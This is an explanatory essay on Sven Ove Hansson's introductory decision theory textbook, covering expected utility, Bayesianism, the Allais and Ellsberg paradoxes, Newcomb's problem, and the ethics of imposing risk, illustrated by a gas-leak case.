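# Sven Ove Hansson's "Decision Theory: A Brief Introduction"

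## What the text is and how it describes a decision

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, between courses of action when they have a goal. Sven Ove Hansson's *Decision Theory: A Brief Introduction* (1994) is a free 94-page textbook for university students new to the subject. Hansson covers the standard formal tools with little mathematics and often points out what a tool omits.

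Hansson, born in 1951, is a Swedish philosopher who works on risk, decisions and the logic of belief change. His undated homepage lists him as a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm and editor-in-chief of the philosophy journal *Theoria*. From 1981 to 1992 he sat on the Swedish National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel, a government body, which helps explain why he uses nuclear waste as an example so often.

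He wrote the text for the participants of a course on risk analysis at Uppsala University. The title page is dated 19 August 1994, with "minor revisions" dated 23 August 2005. Hansson reworked some chapters from a report he had written for the Board in 1990. This is probably *An Overview of Decision Theory*, which his *List of Publications in English* (2016) dates to 1991. The 2005 revisions did not update the bibliography, which stops in 1994 and still lists three of Hansson's own papers as "in press", although one came out in 1993 and another in 1995. For later work, a reader needs a newer book, such as Martin Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009, second edition 2017), which also has two chapters on game theory. Hansson's text has no chapter on that subject.

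Anyone can download the text from KTH, where Hansson's page of *Downloadable texts* lists it as a "compendium". A Harvard repository has an entry for Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994), and someone's online reference library lists the text as a "mimeo" titled *Decision theory: an introduction* (1994). Hansson cites it himself in his encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* (2011), where he dates it 2005. So the text has circulated, but it is harder to tell how many teachers have used it. Hansson names the Uppsala course in his preface, but the teachers of *Decision Theory for Professionals* (2021) at KTH, his own institution, set Peterson's book.

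There are twelve chapters. The first two define the subject and describe how decisions come about, and the next two explain how to write down values and then a whole decision. Rules for choosing take up chapters 5 to 9: expected utility, the Bayesian view that probabilities are degrees of belief, rivals such as prospect theory (a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses), and choice with partial or no knowledge of the probabilities. Chapter 10 is about where a decision begins and ends. Chapter 11 is about decisions that give a person reason to change them as soon as they are made, and chapter 12, three pages long, about voting and other group choices. (In his outline at the start Hansson still puts group choices in chapter 11, so one chapter presumably went in late.)

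### Normative and descriptive theories

Hansson says decision theory is about "goal-directed behaviour in the presence of options". Most of his opening examples are everyday decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella, when to stop looking for a better house, and whether to smoke the next cigarette, given that one does no harm but thousands may kill. He also includes a court that thinks it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, and a committee whose members disagree. Economists, statisticians, psychologists, political scientists and philosophers all work on such questions, but they want different things from a theory, which can be descriptive (about how people actually decide) or normative (about how they should).

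Hansson writes that almost all decision theorists take this "should" to mean "should, in order to be rational". On the standard view, ethical and political norms are settled before decision theory is applied. If a general wants to win a war, the decision theorist tries to tell him how to win it, and leaves to others the question of whether he ought to fight it. The theorist likewise takes as given an executive's aim of making profits or an environmental agency's aim of reducing toxic exposure. The theorist then deals mainly with how to act on poor information, and also with how to coordinate one's own decisions over time and the decisions of several people with each other.

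Hansson reports this division of labour as the practice of the field, but even in 1994 he shows little enthusiasm for it. He remarks that norms of rationality are not the only norms for a decision and may not be the most important. He later attacked the practice of leaving goals to ethics, but he did not change his account of what the field does. The 2011 entry still describes decision theory as being about "means-ends rationality", with outcomes judged by criteria fixed beforehand.

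The line between the two kinds of theory is easy to draw and, in the literature, often blurred. To sharpen it Hansson asks what it would take to refute a theory of each kind, and he proposes three tests:

- **F1.** A theory fails as a description if there is a decision problem in which most people act against it.
- **F2.** A theory fails weakly as a norm if there is a decision problem in which someone can act against it without being irrational.
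- **F3.** A theory fails strictly as a norm if there is a decision problem in which someone who acts in accordance with it cannot be rational.

F2 is a much milder charge against a normative theory than F3. A theory that fails only in the F2 sense may still be one reasonable way to decide, but its defenders are wrong to claim that reason requires it. Where F3 applies, following the theory is itself a mistake. An experimenter can establish F1 by counting how many people decide against the theory, but F2 and F3 depend on a judgement about what reason permits, which counting can't settle.

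Hansson nevertheless expects a theory that fails as a description to be challenged as a norm too. Suppose that a theory's inventor has put it forward as both, as inventors often do, and that experimenters then find a problem in which most subjects violate it. Decision theorists' beliefs and habits are not radically different from other people's, so some of them will very probably share the majority's convictions. They will then say that violating the theory was perfectly reasonable (F2) or even that complying with it would have been irrational (F3). Hansson adds that this has often happened. He offers the argument only as a sociological prediction that objections will come. It doesn't show that they are sound, since most people might just be making a mistake.

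### The final choice and the work before it

Most decisions take time, and Hansson's second chapter covers attempts to divide them into stages. The earliest general attempt he knows of is by the French philosopher Condorcet, who in 1793 distinguished a first discussion of principles, a second discussion that reduces the opinions to a few proposals, and the choice between these. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations, also proposed three phases in 1960: finding an occasion for a decision, finding possible courses of action, and choosing among them. In *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (1976), Henry Mintzberg, Duru Raisinghani and André Théoret kept Simon's phases, renamed identification, development and selection, but no longer put them in a fixed order. For example, a manager who finds none of the proposals acceptable returns to designing new ones, and may then discover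 that the problem was a different one.

Hansson reports that development dominated the other two phases in 21 of the 25 decision processes that Mintzberg and colleagues studied. In those 21, people put most of their effort into finding ready-made solutions or working out new ones. Decision theorists had written almost exclusively about a single routine in the last phase, comparing the finished options and picking one. Mintzberg and colleagues thought this "rather curious", and Hansson calls it "a serious indictment of decision theory".

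How serious this objection is depends partly on the sample. The study looked at "unstructured" decisions, for which an organisation has no ready procedure, so one would expect inventing options to take up much of the work. A study of twenty-five routine purchases would have given a different result. But people are most likely to want a theorist's help with unstructured decisions, so the objection still largely holds.

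Hansson partly defends the focus on the final choice. He argues that this choice makes the whole process a decision process and largely determines the character of everything that leads up to it, so theorists have good reason to study it closely. But he does not think this justifies neglecting the rest of the process almost completely, which he finds is what happens in most normative decision theory. His own text is only a partial exception. He returns in chapter 10 to the questions of which options to consider and how far ahead to look, but the tools in the intervening chapters are for the final choice.

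### Preferences

Choosing well requires a standard of good and bad. According to Hansson, decision theorists leave the choice of standard to moral philosophers and try to express a given standard precisely. One way to do this is with a relation between options. A shopper who likes tomato soup A better than soup B has a preference, written A > B. If the two are equally good, the shopper is indifferent, written A ≡ B. Both relations can be defined using "at least as good as", written ≥. A > B means that A ≥ B holds but B ≥ A does not, and A ≡ B means that both hold.

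Decision theorists usually assume that such a relation has two properties. The first is completeness, which means that for any two things A and B in the range of the relation, either A ≥ B or B ≥ A. Hansson's own musical preferences are incomplete. He does not know whether he thinks Bach's Goldberg Variations are better than Beethoven's Ninth, worse, or equally good. He would be indifferent only if he had judged them equally good. Such gaps do little harm. A shopper who prefers soup A to both B and C can buy A without ranking the other two, and a voter need not rank the parties she does not vote for. Hansson points out that people acquire most of their preferences, which can take time and effort, so we should expect gaps. He still assumes completeness in most of what follows, because decision theorists traditionally do, but warns that it is often "a highly problematic assumption".

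The second property is transitivity: if A > B and B > C, then A > C. Hansson gives the example of Bob, who may choose one record as a present. Bob prefers Mozart to Haydn, Haydn to Beethoven, and Beethoven to Mozart, so whichever record he takes, there is another he would rather have. These preferences cause him no trouble until he has to choose, but then they can't guide his choice, which is Hansson's reason for wanting strict preference to be transitive.

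Decision theorists commonly extend transitivity to indifference, but this can lead to a contradiction. Hansson imagines 1,000 cups of coffee, numbered C0 to C999, with no sugar in the first, one grain in the second, two in the third and so on. Nobody can taste a single grain, so C0 ≡ C1, C1 ≡ C2, and so on up to C998 ≡ C999. If indifference is transitive, it follows that C0 ≡ C999. But C999 is noticeably sweet, and Hansson likes C0 much better because he takes his coffee without sugar.

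Hansson leaves it as an exercise to show that the same cups are also a counterexample to the transitivity of ≥. Neighbouring cups are equally good, so each cup is at least as good as the one before it: C1 ≥ C0, C2 ≥ C1, and so on. Transitivity then gives C999 ≥ C0, which contradicts C0 > C999. The example does not challenge the transitivity of strict preference. The problem arises because the drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, which is hardly irrational.

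The other way to express a standard is with numbers, which decision theorists call utilities. Hansson illustrates this by grading philosophers, giving 50 to Bertrand Russell, 35 each to Popper and Quine, 20 to Sartre and 1 to Heidegger, but he concedes that nobody can say what such numbers measure. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. Anyone who assigns a utility to every option therefore accepts completeness and transitivity, for indifference as well as for preference. Utilities cannot represent Bob's tastes, because Mozart's number would have to be larger than itself.

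### The matrix and the four states of knowledge

The standard format for the final choice is the decision matrix. Its rows are the options. Its columns are the states of nature, the possible ways in which things outside the decision-maker's control may turn out. (Hansson thinks the term a poor one, since it also covers what other people will do, and would have preferred "scenario".) Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state. For the umbrella, with Hansson's utilities added, the matrix looks like this:

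| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Dry clothes, heavy suitcase: 15 | Dry clothes, heavy suitcase: 15 |
| No umbrella | Soaked clothes, light suitcase: 0 | Dry clothes, light suitcase: 18 |

The extra weight lowers the value of an outcome by 3 units, and a soaking lowers it by 18. Taking the umbrella is better by 15 if it rains and worse by 3 if it does not, so neither row is best in both columns.

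Such a table requires a closed list of options, meaning that none will be added later, and the options must be mutually exclusive. In real life the list is very often open, but theorists close it because an open list does not generally allow a definitive solution. Hansson illustrates mutual exclusivity with Bob, who says he is choosing between a morning lecture on Kant and an evening concert. His friend Cynthia points out that he could go to both, so he has three options: only the lecture, only the concert, or both. (Strictly there are four, since he could also stay at home.)

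The matrix alone does not settle whether to take the umbrella. That depends on what the decision-maker knows about the weather, and Hansson distinguishes four cases:

| State of knowledge | What the decision-maker knows | The umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Which state will obtain | It will rain |
| Risk | All the probabilities | The chance of rain is 10 per cent |
| Uncertainty | Something about the probabilities | The chance is above 5 and below 99 per cent |
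| Ignorance | The possible states, but nothing about their probabilities | It may rain or it may not |

Only the first case is easy. If rain is certain, the second column can be ignored, and the option with utility 15 is better than the one with utility 0. Under risk, the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of an option's utilities weighted by their probabilities.

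In 1921 the economist Frank Knight complained that people used "risk" for two different things, one measurable and the other not. He proposed to keep the word for the measurable kind and call the other "uncertainty". R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa drew a similar distinction in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, where "uncertainty" means that the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. Hansson objects that many decisions, perhaps most, fall between known and completely unknown probabilities. On the morning he wrote his example, he had left his umbrella at home without knowing the probability of rain, but he could still give the range shown in the table. He therefore uses "uncertainty" for partial knowledge and "ignorance" for the complete lack of it. Luce and Raiffa's "uncertainty" is thus Hansson's "ignorance", and their scheme has no name for what he calls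 "uncertainty".

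## Whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is known or partly known

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent, or 0.1. If an option's possible outcomes have utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + ... + pₙuₙ

If the chance of rain is 0.1, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 15 = 15. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so anyone who wants to maximise expected utility should leave it. At a 0.5 chance of rain, leaving it is worth only 9, so taking it is better. If p is the chance of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 18(1 − p), which equals 15 when p = 1/6, so taking it is better whenever the chance of rain is above 1/6.

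Rain is a convenient example because professional weather forecasters estimate its probability well. Hansson reports that it rains on about 10 per cent of the days to which they give a 10 per cent chance of rain. Horse-race bookmakers are also well calibrated, but most other experts are overconfident, including physicians judging their own diagnoses. In one study, as people's confidence in their predictions rose from 0.5 to 1, the share that came true rose only from 0.5 to 0.75. When only subjective estimates are available, Hansson sees no very compelling argument for maximising expected utility.

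The earliest theorists, who studied games of chance in the seventeenth century, averaged money rather than utility. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed a problem for them, now known as the St Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives 1 gold coin if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. (Hansson's prose mistakenly gives the nth payment as 2ⁿ. Payments of 1, 2 and 4 make it 2ⁿ⁻¹, as in his own sum.) The first head comes on the nth toss with probability 1/2ⁿ, so each of the infinitely many possible tosses adds half a coin to the average, which is therefore infinite. A player who maximises expected money should then stake a whole fortune on a single game.

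In 1738, Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli gave what is still the usual answer. An extra coin is worth less to people the more they already have, and he proposed that utility grows as the logarithm of wealth. For a player who owns nothing else, the nth payment then has utility (n − 1) log 2. The average of these is log 2, so the game is worth as much as 2 coins for certain. This resolves the paradox for money, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out that it returns if the prizes are amounts of utility. Some philosophers reply that utility has an upper limit, and others that one should treat very small probabilities as zero.

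### Bayesianism and the sure-thing principle

A forecaster's 10 per cent rests on how often it has rained in similar conditions. Bayesians take probabilities to be degrees of belief, which a person can have about anything. Hansson sums up their view of a rational person in four principles:

1. Her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.
2. She has a degree of belief in every proposition.
3. When she learns that B is true, her new probability for A is her old probability for A given B, written p(A|B) and equal to p(A and B)/p(B).
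4. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Hansson's example of someone who breaks the first principle is a person who assigns probability 0.5 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to rain or snow. These numbers are consistent, since snow without rain could account for the other 0.1. He presumably meant 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for rain or snow.

Because of the second principle, a Bayesian always assigns a probability to rain and never decides under uncertainty or ignorance. Bayesians disagree about where that probability comes from. Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti allowed people to start with any probabilities that obey the laws of probability, provided they revise them correctly. Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes thought that a given body of information allows only one assignment.

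The main support for Bayesianism is a theorem that Savage published in 1954. He started from a person's preferences between options, without assuming any probabilities or utilities, and listed axioms that he thought reasonable preferences must satisfy. He then proved that anyone who satisfies them always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, according to some probability function and some utility function. The person need not calculate anything or know that these functions exist. But some of the assumptions are strong. The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out in the survey chapter *Decision Theory* that the theorem requires, for every outcome, an option that produces it in every state. For example, there would have to be an option that makes the person very happy even if the world ends tomorrow.

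The most important axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same outcome in some state, replacing that outcome with another in both options should not affect the choice between them. Hansson imagines a host who tosses a coin to decide on dessert. His guest chooses whether to get fruit or pie on heads, and gets nothing on tails either way. The host then remembers that he has ice cream and promises it on tails. Under the principle, if the guest chose fruit before, she must choose fruit now.

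### Allais's choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. The prizes are in millions of francs, and the probabilities stand at the head of the columns:

| | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. No utility function u fits both preferences:

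- A over B: u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).
- D over C: 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The conclusions contradict each other no matter how much a person values money. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Without the middle column, where the two options in each pair pay the same, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

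The theory therefore fails as a description by Hansson's test F1. Savage still thought it held as a norm, and he took such results to show that most people, himself included, need to get better at making decisions. According to Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Savage made Allais's choices too, and then reasoned himself back into agreement with his own theory.

The philosopher L. J. Cohen took the opposite view in 1982. He held that people reason correctly about probability unless something like inattention or wishful thinking clouds their judgement, so if they generally choose in a certain way, there must be a good reason for it. An experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman makes this hard to believe. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third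 chance of saving all 600. In this version, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When the experimenters described the same programmes by the number who would die, 78 per cent chose the gamble. Many of the people who answered both versions wanted to keep both answers but also wanted to be consistent. Hansson cites a defence of these choices by Dina Berkeley and Patrick Humphreys, who argue that "200 will be saved" may leave room for saving more, while "400 will die" does not. Even if that works, Cohen needs a similar defence for every common pattern of choice. Allais's choices fit his view better, since many people stand by them after reflection.

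According to Stefánsson, the view that Allais's choices are rational is particularly popular among philosophers, while most economists still accept expected utility as a norm. In one argument for the economists' view, the chooser learns, before she decides, whether the 0.89 event has happened. If it has not, she faces the same choice in both problems: 100 million for certain, or ten chances in eleven of 500 million. If she considers only the prizes she can still win, she will choose the same way both times, and in one of the problems she will go against her original preference. She might even pay not to learn whether the event has happened. Thoma also gives the reply that she can make a plan at the beginning and keep to it. That avoids the trouble, but prizes she can no longer win will then affect her choice.

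Another response keeps expected utility but broadens what counts as an outcome. In regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, utility depends both on what people receive and on how it compares with what another option would have given them. Hansson thinks this offers a simple explanation of Allais's choices, because someone who gets nothing from B has more to regret than someone who gets nothing from D. But the explanation fails on his own matrix, where both options in each pair depend on the same draw. In the last column, B and D both pay nothing and the rejected option would have paid 100 million, so the regret is the same. In the middle column there is no regret. The explanation works only if the two options have separate draws, because then someone who gets nothing from D would probably have got nothing from C either.

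Tversky warned in 1975 that if we can redescribe outcomes without limit, we can make any choice satisfy the axioms, which leaves the theory empty. Hansson replies that we can limit what we add to the descriptions, as regret theory does by adding only regret. Thoma describes a more general limit from the philosopher John Broome, who counts two outcomes as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. This keeps the theory from being empty, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, and the axioms do not supply one.

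Kahneman and Tversky offered prospect theory in 1979 only as a description of how people decide. People first edit a problem by fixing a reference point, usually what they have now, and often ignoring very improbable events. They then evaluate gains and losses from that point, giving losses more weight, and replace each probability with a "decision weight". A cut in the chance of a leak from 0.01 to 0 seems larger to them than a cut from 0.11 to 0.10. Hansson does not consider this irrational, since people may reasonably object to living with even the possibility of some events.

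In later theories, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the option's outcomes as well as on its probability. John Quiggin published the first of these rank-dependent theories in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman revised prospect theory along the same lines in 1992. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version as a norm, in which a function r gives the weight a person puts on the better outcomes. If r(p) = p² and the chance of rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella has the value of its worst outcome, 0, plus r(0.9) times the 18 units that dry weather would add, or 14.58. This is less than the 15 units for taking the umbrella, so she takes it, though leaving it has the higher expected utility. If 500 million is worth twice as much to her as 100 million, and winning nothing has utility 0, the same function yields Allais's choices.

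### When the chance is only partly known

All of this assumed a definite probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. Bet I pays $100 if it is red, and bet II pays $100 if it is black. Bet III pays $100 for red or yellow, and bet IV for black or yellow. People often prefer I to II and IV to III. For a Bayesian, the first preference means that red is more probable than black. The second means that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and hence that black is more probable than red, so no probability function allows both preferences.

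The choices still have an obvious motive, since the chance of winning is exactly 1/3 with bet I and 2/3 with bet IV, but could be anything from 0 to 2/3 with bet II and from 1/3 to 1 with bet III. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce identified the underlying problem in 1878. We assign a probability of 1/2 to heads both for a penny that nobody has tossed and for one that has landed heads in half of a million tosses, yet we know far more about the second penny. Peirce concluded that describing a state of belief requires two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it.

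Later theorists have expressed partial knowledge either as a set of possible probabilities, such as "between 5 and 20 per cent", or by grading each probability for its reliability. Hansson notes an awkwardness in all such measures, which is that they try to be precise about a lack of precision. He presents five rules that use them. Applied to the umbrella, they compare as follows:

| Rule | Procedure | Leave the umbrella if |
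|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | Find the lowest expected utility each option could have, and choose the option for which it is highest | The highest possible chance of rain is below 1/6 |
| Reliability-weighted expected utility | Average the possible probabilities, giving the more reliable ones more weight, and maximise expected utility | The average chance is below 1/6 |
| Ellsberg's index | Average an option's expected utility on the best estimate with its lowest possible one, according to confidence in the estimate | The estimate is low and confidence in it is high |
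| Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's rule | Discard the probabilities that are too unreliable, then apply maximin expected utility | The highest remaining chance is below 1/6 |
| Isaac Levi's three tests | Keep the options that are best on some possible probability, then those that best keep such options open, then take the one with the best worst case | The highest possible chance is below 1/6 |

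Suppose the chance of rain lies between 0.05 and 0.5. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility between 9 and 17.1, while taking it always has 15. Under maximin expected utility, we choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, so we take the umbrella. Hansson calls this rule extremely prudent, and the choice does rest on the lowest value, 9, however doubtful a 0.5 chance of rain may be.

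Ellsberg's index is less strict. With ρ (a number from 0 to 1) for confidence in the best estimate, an option scores

ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest possible expected utility)

If the best estimate is 0.1, leaving the umbrella scores 16.2ρ + 9(1 − ρ), or 9 + 7.2ρ. This is more than 15 only if ρ is above 5/6. So a person who is 80 per cent confident in the estimate should take the umbrella, although she would leave it if she knew the chance of rain was 0.1.

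Hansson does not choose between the rules, whose inventors had criticised one another at length. He recommends "methodological pluralism" for applied work, which means trying several measures and rules and comparing the results. The question is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes further rules without endorsing one. It also reports Miriam Schoenfield's more basic objection, that there is no good practical reason to avoid unknown probabilities.

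Adam Elga has raised a dilemma for every such rule, which Thoma summarises. Permissive rules allow any option that is best on some possible probability. Suppose the chance of rain lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and someone is offered a bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not, followed by a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Under a permissive rule, she may refuse both, although taking both guarantees her $5. Rules that always pick a single option face a different problem. They fix exact betting odds, which would be strange when the evidence is too weak to fix a probability. Defenders of permissive rules answer the first problem by having her take her earlier choices into account.

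Trying several decision rules is sensible when they agree, because the decision then does not depend on which of them is right. When they disagree, someone still has to choose between them, and an analyst who has tried five rules can easily report the one that gives the answer the client wanted.

### Choices that bear on the probabilities

Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather, but studying affects the chance of passing an exam. In one of Hansson's examples, a student assigns 10 units to passing and −5 to reading the textbook. If she uses the same probability of passing whether or not she reads, not reading always comes out 5 units better. Richard Jeffrey (1965) proposed using the probability of passing given each option instead. Reading is then worth 10p(pass|read) − 5 and not reading 10p(pass|not read), so she should read only if reading raises her chance of passing by more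 than 0.5.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, challenges this remedy. A transparent box holds $1,000. A covered box holds $1,000,000 if an almost infallible predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Jeffrey's calculation favours taking only the covered box. But the box's contents are already settled, and whatever they are, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. Causal decision theorists consider only what a choice would cause, so they take both.

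Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended that answer, also described a case that it does not settle. Death will meet a man tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, based on a reliable prediction, made weeks ago, of where he will be. Whichever city the man decides on, he has reason to expect Death there and to prefer the other. Reed Richter added that the man's mother lives in Damascus, so he could at least visit her before he died. Hansson thinks that going to Damascus is then clearly the most reasonable choice, though still an unstable one, which would mean that a rational decision need not be stable.

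## Whom to endanger in a gas leak, and what decision theory leaves to ethics

Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and someone has to decide at once what to do. Only one repairman at hand can stop the leak. If he goes in, he will fix it but has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion immediately afterwards. The other option is to release the gas outdoors, which puts the repairman in no particular danger but gives each of 10,000 people near the factory a 0.001 chance of dying from the fumes.

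The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for the repair and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 for the release, so minimising expected deaths means sending the repairman. Hansson grants that this is also a fairly safe way to minimise actual deaths. (If the neighbours' deaths are independent, the chance that the gas kills nobody is about 1 in 22,000.) But he thinks a rational person may refuse to send the man, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

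Hansson claims only that refusing to send him can be rational, not that sending him would be irrational. By his own tests, the case therefore counts against expected utility only in the weak sense, F2. Even that is open to dispute, because refusing means accepting about nine more expected deaths, and the neighbours have rights too. Refusing makes sense only if imposing a 0.9 chance of death on one person is much worse than imposing a 0.001 chance on each of 10,000.

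### Seat belts, single choices and nuclear war

The gas leak case tests the usual argument for maximising expected utility in risk analysis. Risk analysts mostly measure the severity of an outcome by something anyone can count, such as deaths, and multiply it by the outcome's probability. One analyst whom Hansson quotes considered a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people. For each reactor, such a meltdown has a probability of 1 in 100 million per year, so it adds 0.0005 expected deaths a year, about two per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents. Such a figure, if correct, is correct for everybody, so expert advice has a larger role than it does when utilities differ from person to person.

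The argument for minimising expected deaths is that it will minimise actual deaths in the long run. Suppose that a region can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance evens out, so if the figures are right, about 100 more people a year will actually die without the law.

When a choice stands alone, chance does not even out, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to maximise expected utility. He compares a 0.001 chance of an event that kills 50 people with a 0.1 chance of an event that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, which favours risking the larger accident. But in both cases the most likely result is that nobody dies, and the chooser cannot know which option will lead to fewer deaths.

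A decision about a rare accident need not be judged alone. A regulator can decide to minimise expected damage in all decisions about chemicals, and the rare accidents then even out across the whole group. The larger the group, the larger the catastrophes that can be evened out. One limit is practical, since people can't process every issue at once and have to divide decisions into bundles. The way they divide them can change the result. For example, protecting workers from radiation may get a higher priority when it is grouped with other radiation issues than with other issues of workplace safety. The other limit is absolute, because a nuclear war could not be evened out even if every human decision aimed at the highest expected utility. Hansson's example is the Pentagon, which secretly assigned utilities to an accidental nuclear strike and to a failure to answer an attack, and used them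 in designing its command systems.

The repairman's case goes further, because Hansson applies it to situations where the long-run argument works. Over ten such leaks, sending someone in each time would kill about nine people, and releasing the gas would kill about a hundred. Averaging over many leaks makes those totals predictable, but it has no bearing on whether it is fair to put nearly all the danger on one person at a time.

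### Unreliable numbers and misleading comparisons

The calculation also requires good probabilities, and risk analysts seldom have them. They know from observed death rates what heavy exposure to asbestos does. But for most chemicals, the evidence comes from other species exposed to different doses than people are, and often by a different route. Experts fill the gaps with estimates, and they are often overconfident. Hansson mentions geotechnical engineers who were too sure of their estimates of a clay foundation's strength.

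Overconfidence is most harmful when an analyst combines many estimates. The Reactor Safety Study, which a US regulator published in 1975, used ranges of failure rates at each level of its analysis. The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues warned that if experts make such ranges too narrow at several levels, the errors compound instead of cancelling. Hansson suggests that the public's tendency to treat very small probabilities as larger than they are may help correct for experts' overconfidence. When an overconfident expert puts the chance of a failure at 0.01 per cent, it may be wiser to act as if it were higher. He concedes that this correction is far from reliable, since it also distorts accurate probabilities.

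Another misuse is to compare risks that are not options in the same decision. For example, a producer can hire an analyst to tell people that they must accept a new technology because it is less likely to kill them than a meteorite. Similarly, the risk from pesticide residues is negligible compared with the risk from natural carcinogens in food, but accepting the residues does not reduce the natural carcinogens, so it is not irrational to refuse the residues while tolerating the natural carcinogens. Hansson points out that if we accepted every new risk smaller than one we already accept, we would all be dead. Comparing the repair with the release is legitimate because the decision-maker has to choose one of them.

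### The same choice with other numbers

Hansson had used a similar case in the Swedish article *Risker och rationalitet* (1987). He wrote that most people would accept an industrial process that gives each of 50,000 people a yearly 1 in 100,000 chance of death, but that very few would accept one that gives a single person a 50 per cent chance. He also noted that managers of nuclear power plants can keep each repair worker's radiation dose low by hiring many workers for a few minutes each, but that this considerably raises the expected harm to the whole group. Most people would probably not accept an unlimited increase in that harm. He concluded that both the individual's risk and the total matter, and that there is more than one rational way to weigh them.

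He gives another version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry that he revised in 2022. There the choice is between a 0.9 chance of death for one person and a 0.01 chance for each of a hundred. If the deaths are independent, the three versions compare as follows, with the option that endangers one person first:

| Version | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
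|---|---|---|
| Swedish article: one at 0.5, or 50,000 at 0.00001 | 0.5 or 0.5 | 50% or 39% |
| The text: one at 0.9, or 10,000 at 0.001 | 0.9 or 10 | 90% or over 99.99% |
| Encyclopedia: one at 0.9, or 100 at 0.01 | 0.9 or 1.0 | 90% or 63% |

In the encyclopedia version, expected utility still favours endangering the one person, but spreading the danger adds only 0.1 expected deaths, compared with 9.1 in the gas leak. It also raises the chance that nobody dies from 10 to about 37 per cent. This makes the refusal to endanger the one person much easier to accept, but it also makes the case weaker evidence about fairness, because someone could spread the danger just to have the best chance of no deaths. That motive is absent in the gas leak, where the release is almost certain to kill someone.

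### What each discipline left to the other

According to the 1994 text, the generally accepted view is that ethics sets the goals before decision theory begins. The gas leak fits badly with this division of labour. The unfairness to the repairman is a moral matter, but it comes from how the probabilities are distributed, which the accepted view assigns to decision theory. Hansson did not draw this conclusion in the text.

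Ten years later, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson repeated the passages on seat belts and the gas leak almost word for word, this time as part of an argument about ethics. On the conventional view, once we know how good X and Y are, we can derive the value of a 50 per cent chance of each. Hansson calls this view "grossly misleading". He argues that we often have more experience of uncertain things than of certain ones, so he sees no reason to discard our judgements about risks and rebuild them from judgements about certain outcomes. He thinks we should adjust both kinds of judgement until they fit together better.

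Hansson also objects that expected utility is impersonal. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total harm to health. The people who live next to it bear all the harm and get only a small share of the benefits, but a standard risk-benefit analysis adds up the harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. Risks always involve people who take them, run them or impose them on others. Hansson thinks this explains part of the quarrel over nuclear power, whose supporters point out how small the risks are, while its opponents question the act of risking a disaster.

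The encyclopedia entry illustrates the gap with two people who each throw a brick from a high building. One throws it onto somebody below, and the other throws it without first checking whether anyone is there. Hansson argues that a calculation of probabilities does not obviously express the moral difference between these acts. An account of that difference has to distinguish intended harm from risk, and risks that people accept from risks that others impose on them.

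In 2010 Hansson argued that decision theory, though mostly good for ethics, had harmed it in two ways. One was that moral philosophers left risk-taking and risk imposition to decision theorists, who left moral questions to moral philosophers. As a result, neither discipline studied the moral side of these acts. He proposed that moral philosophers deal with risk themselves.

The other harm is that ethics adopted the idea, reflected in the form of a decision matrix, that an act must be judged only by how it alone is linked to its possible outcomes. But some harms come only from many acts together, as with the smoker's thousands of cigarettes. Hansson holds that an act's combined effect with other acts, by the same person or by others, is a valid reason for or against it, even if nobody can isolate what the single act contributes.

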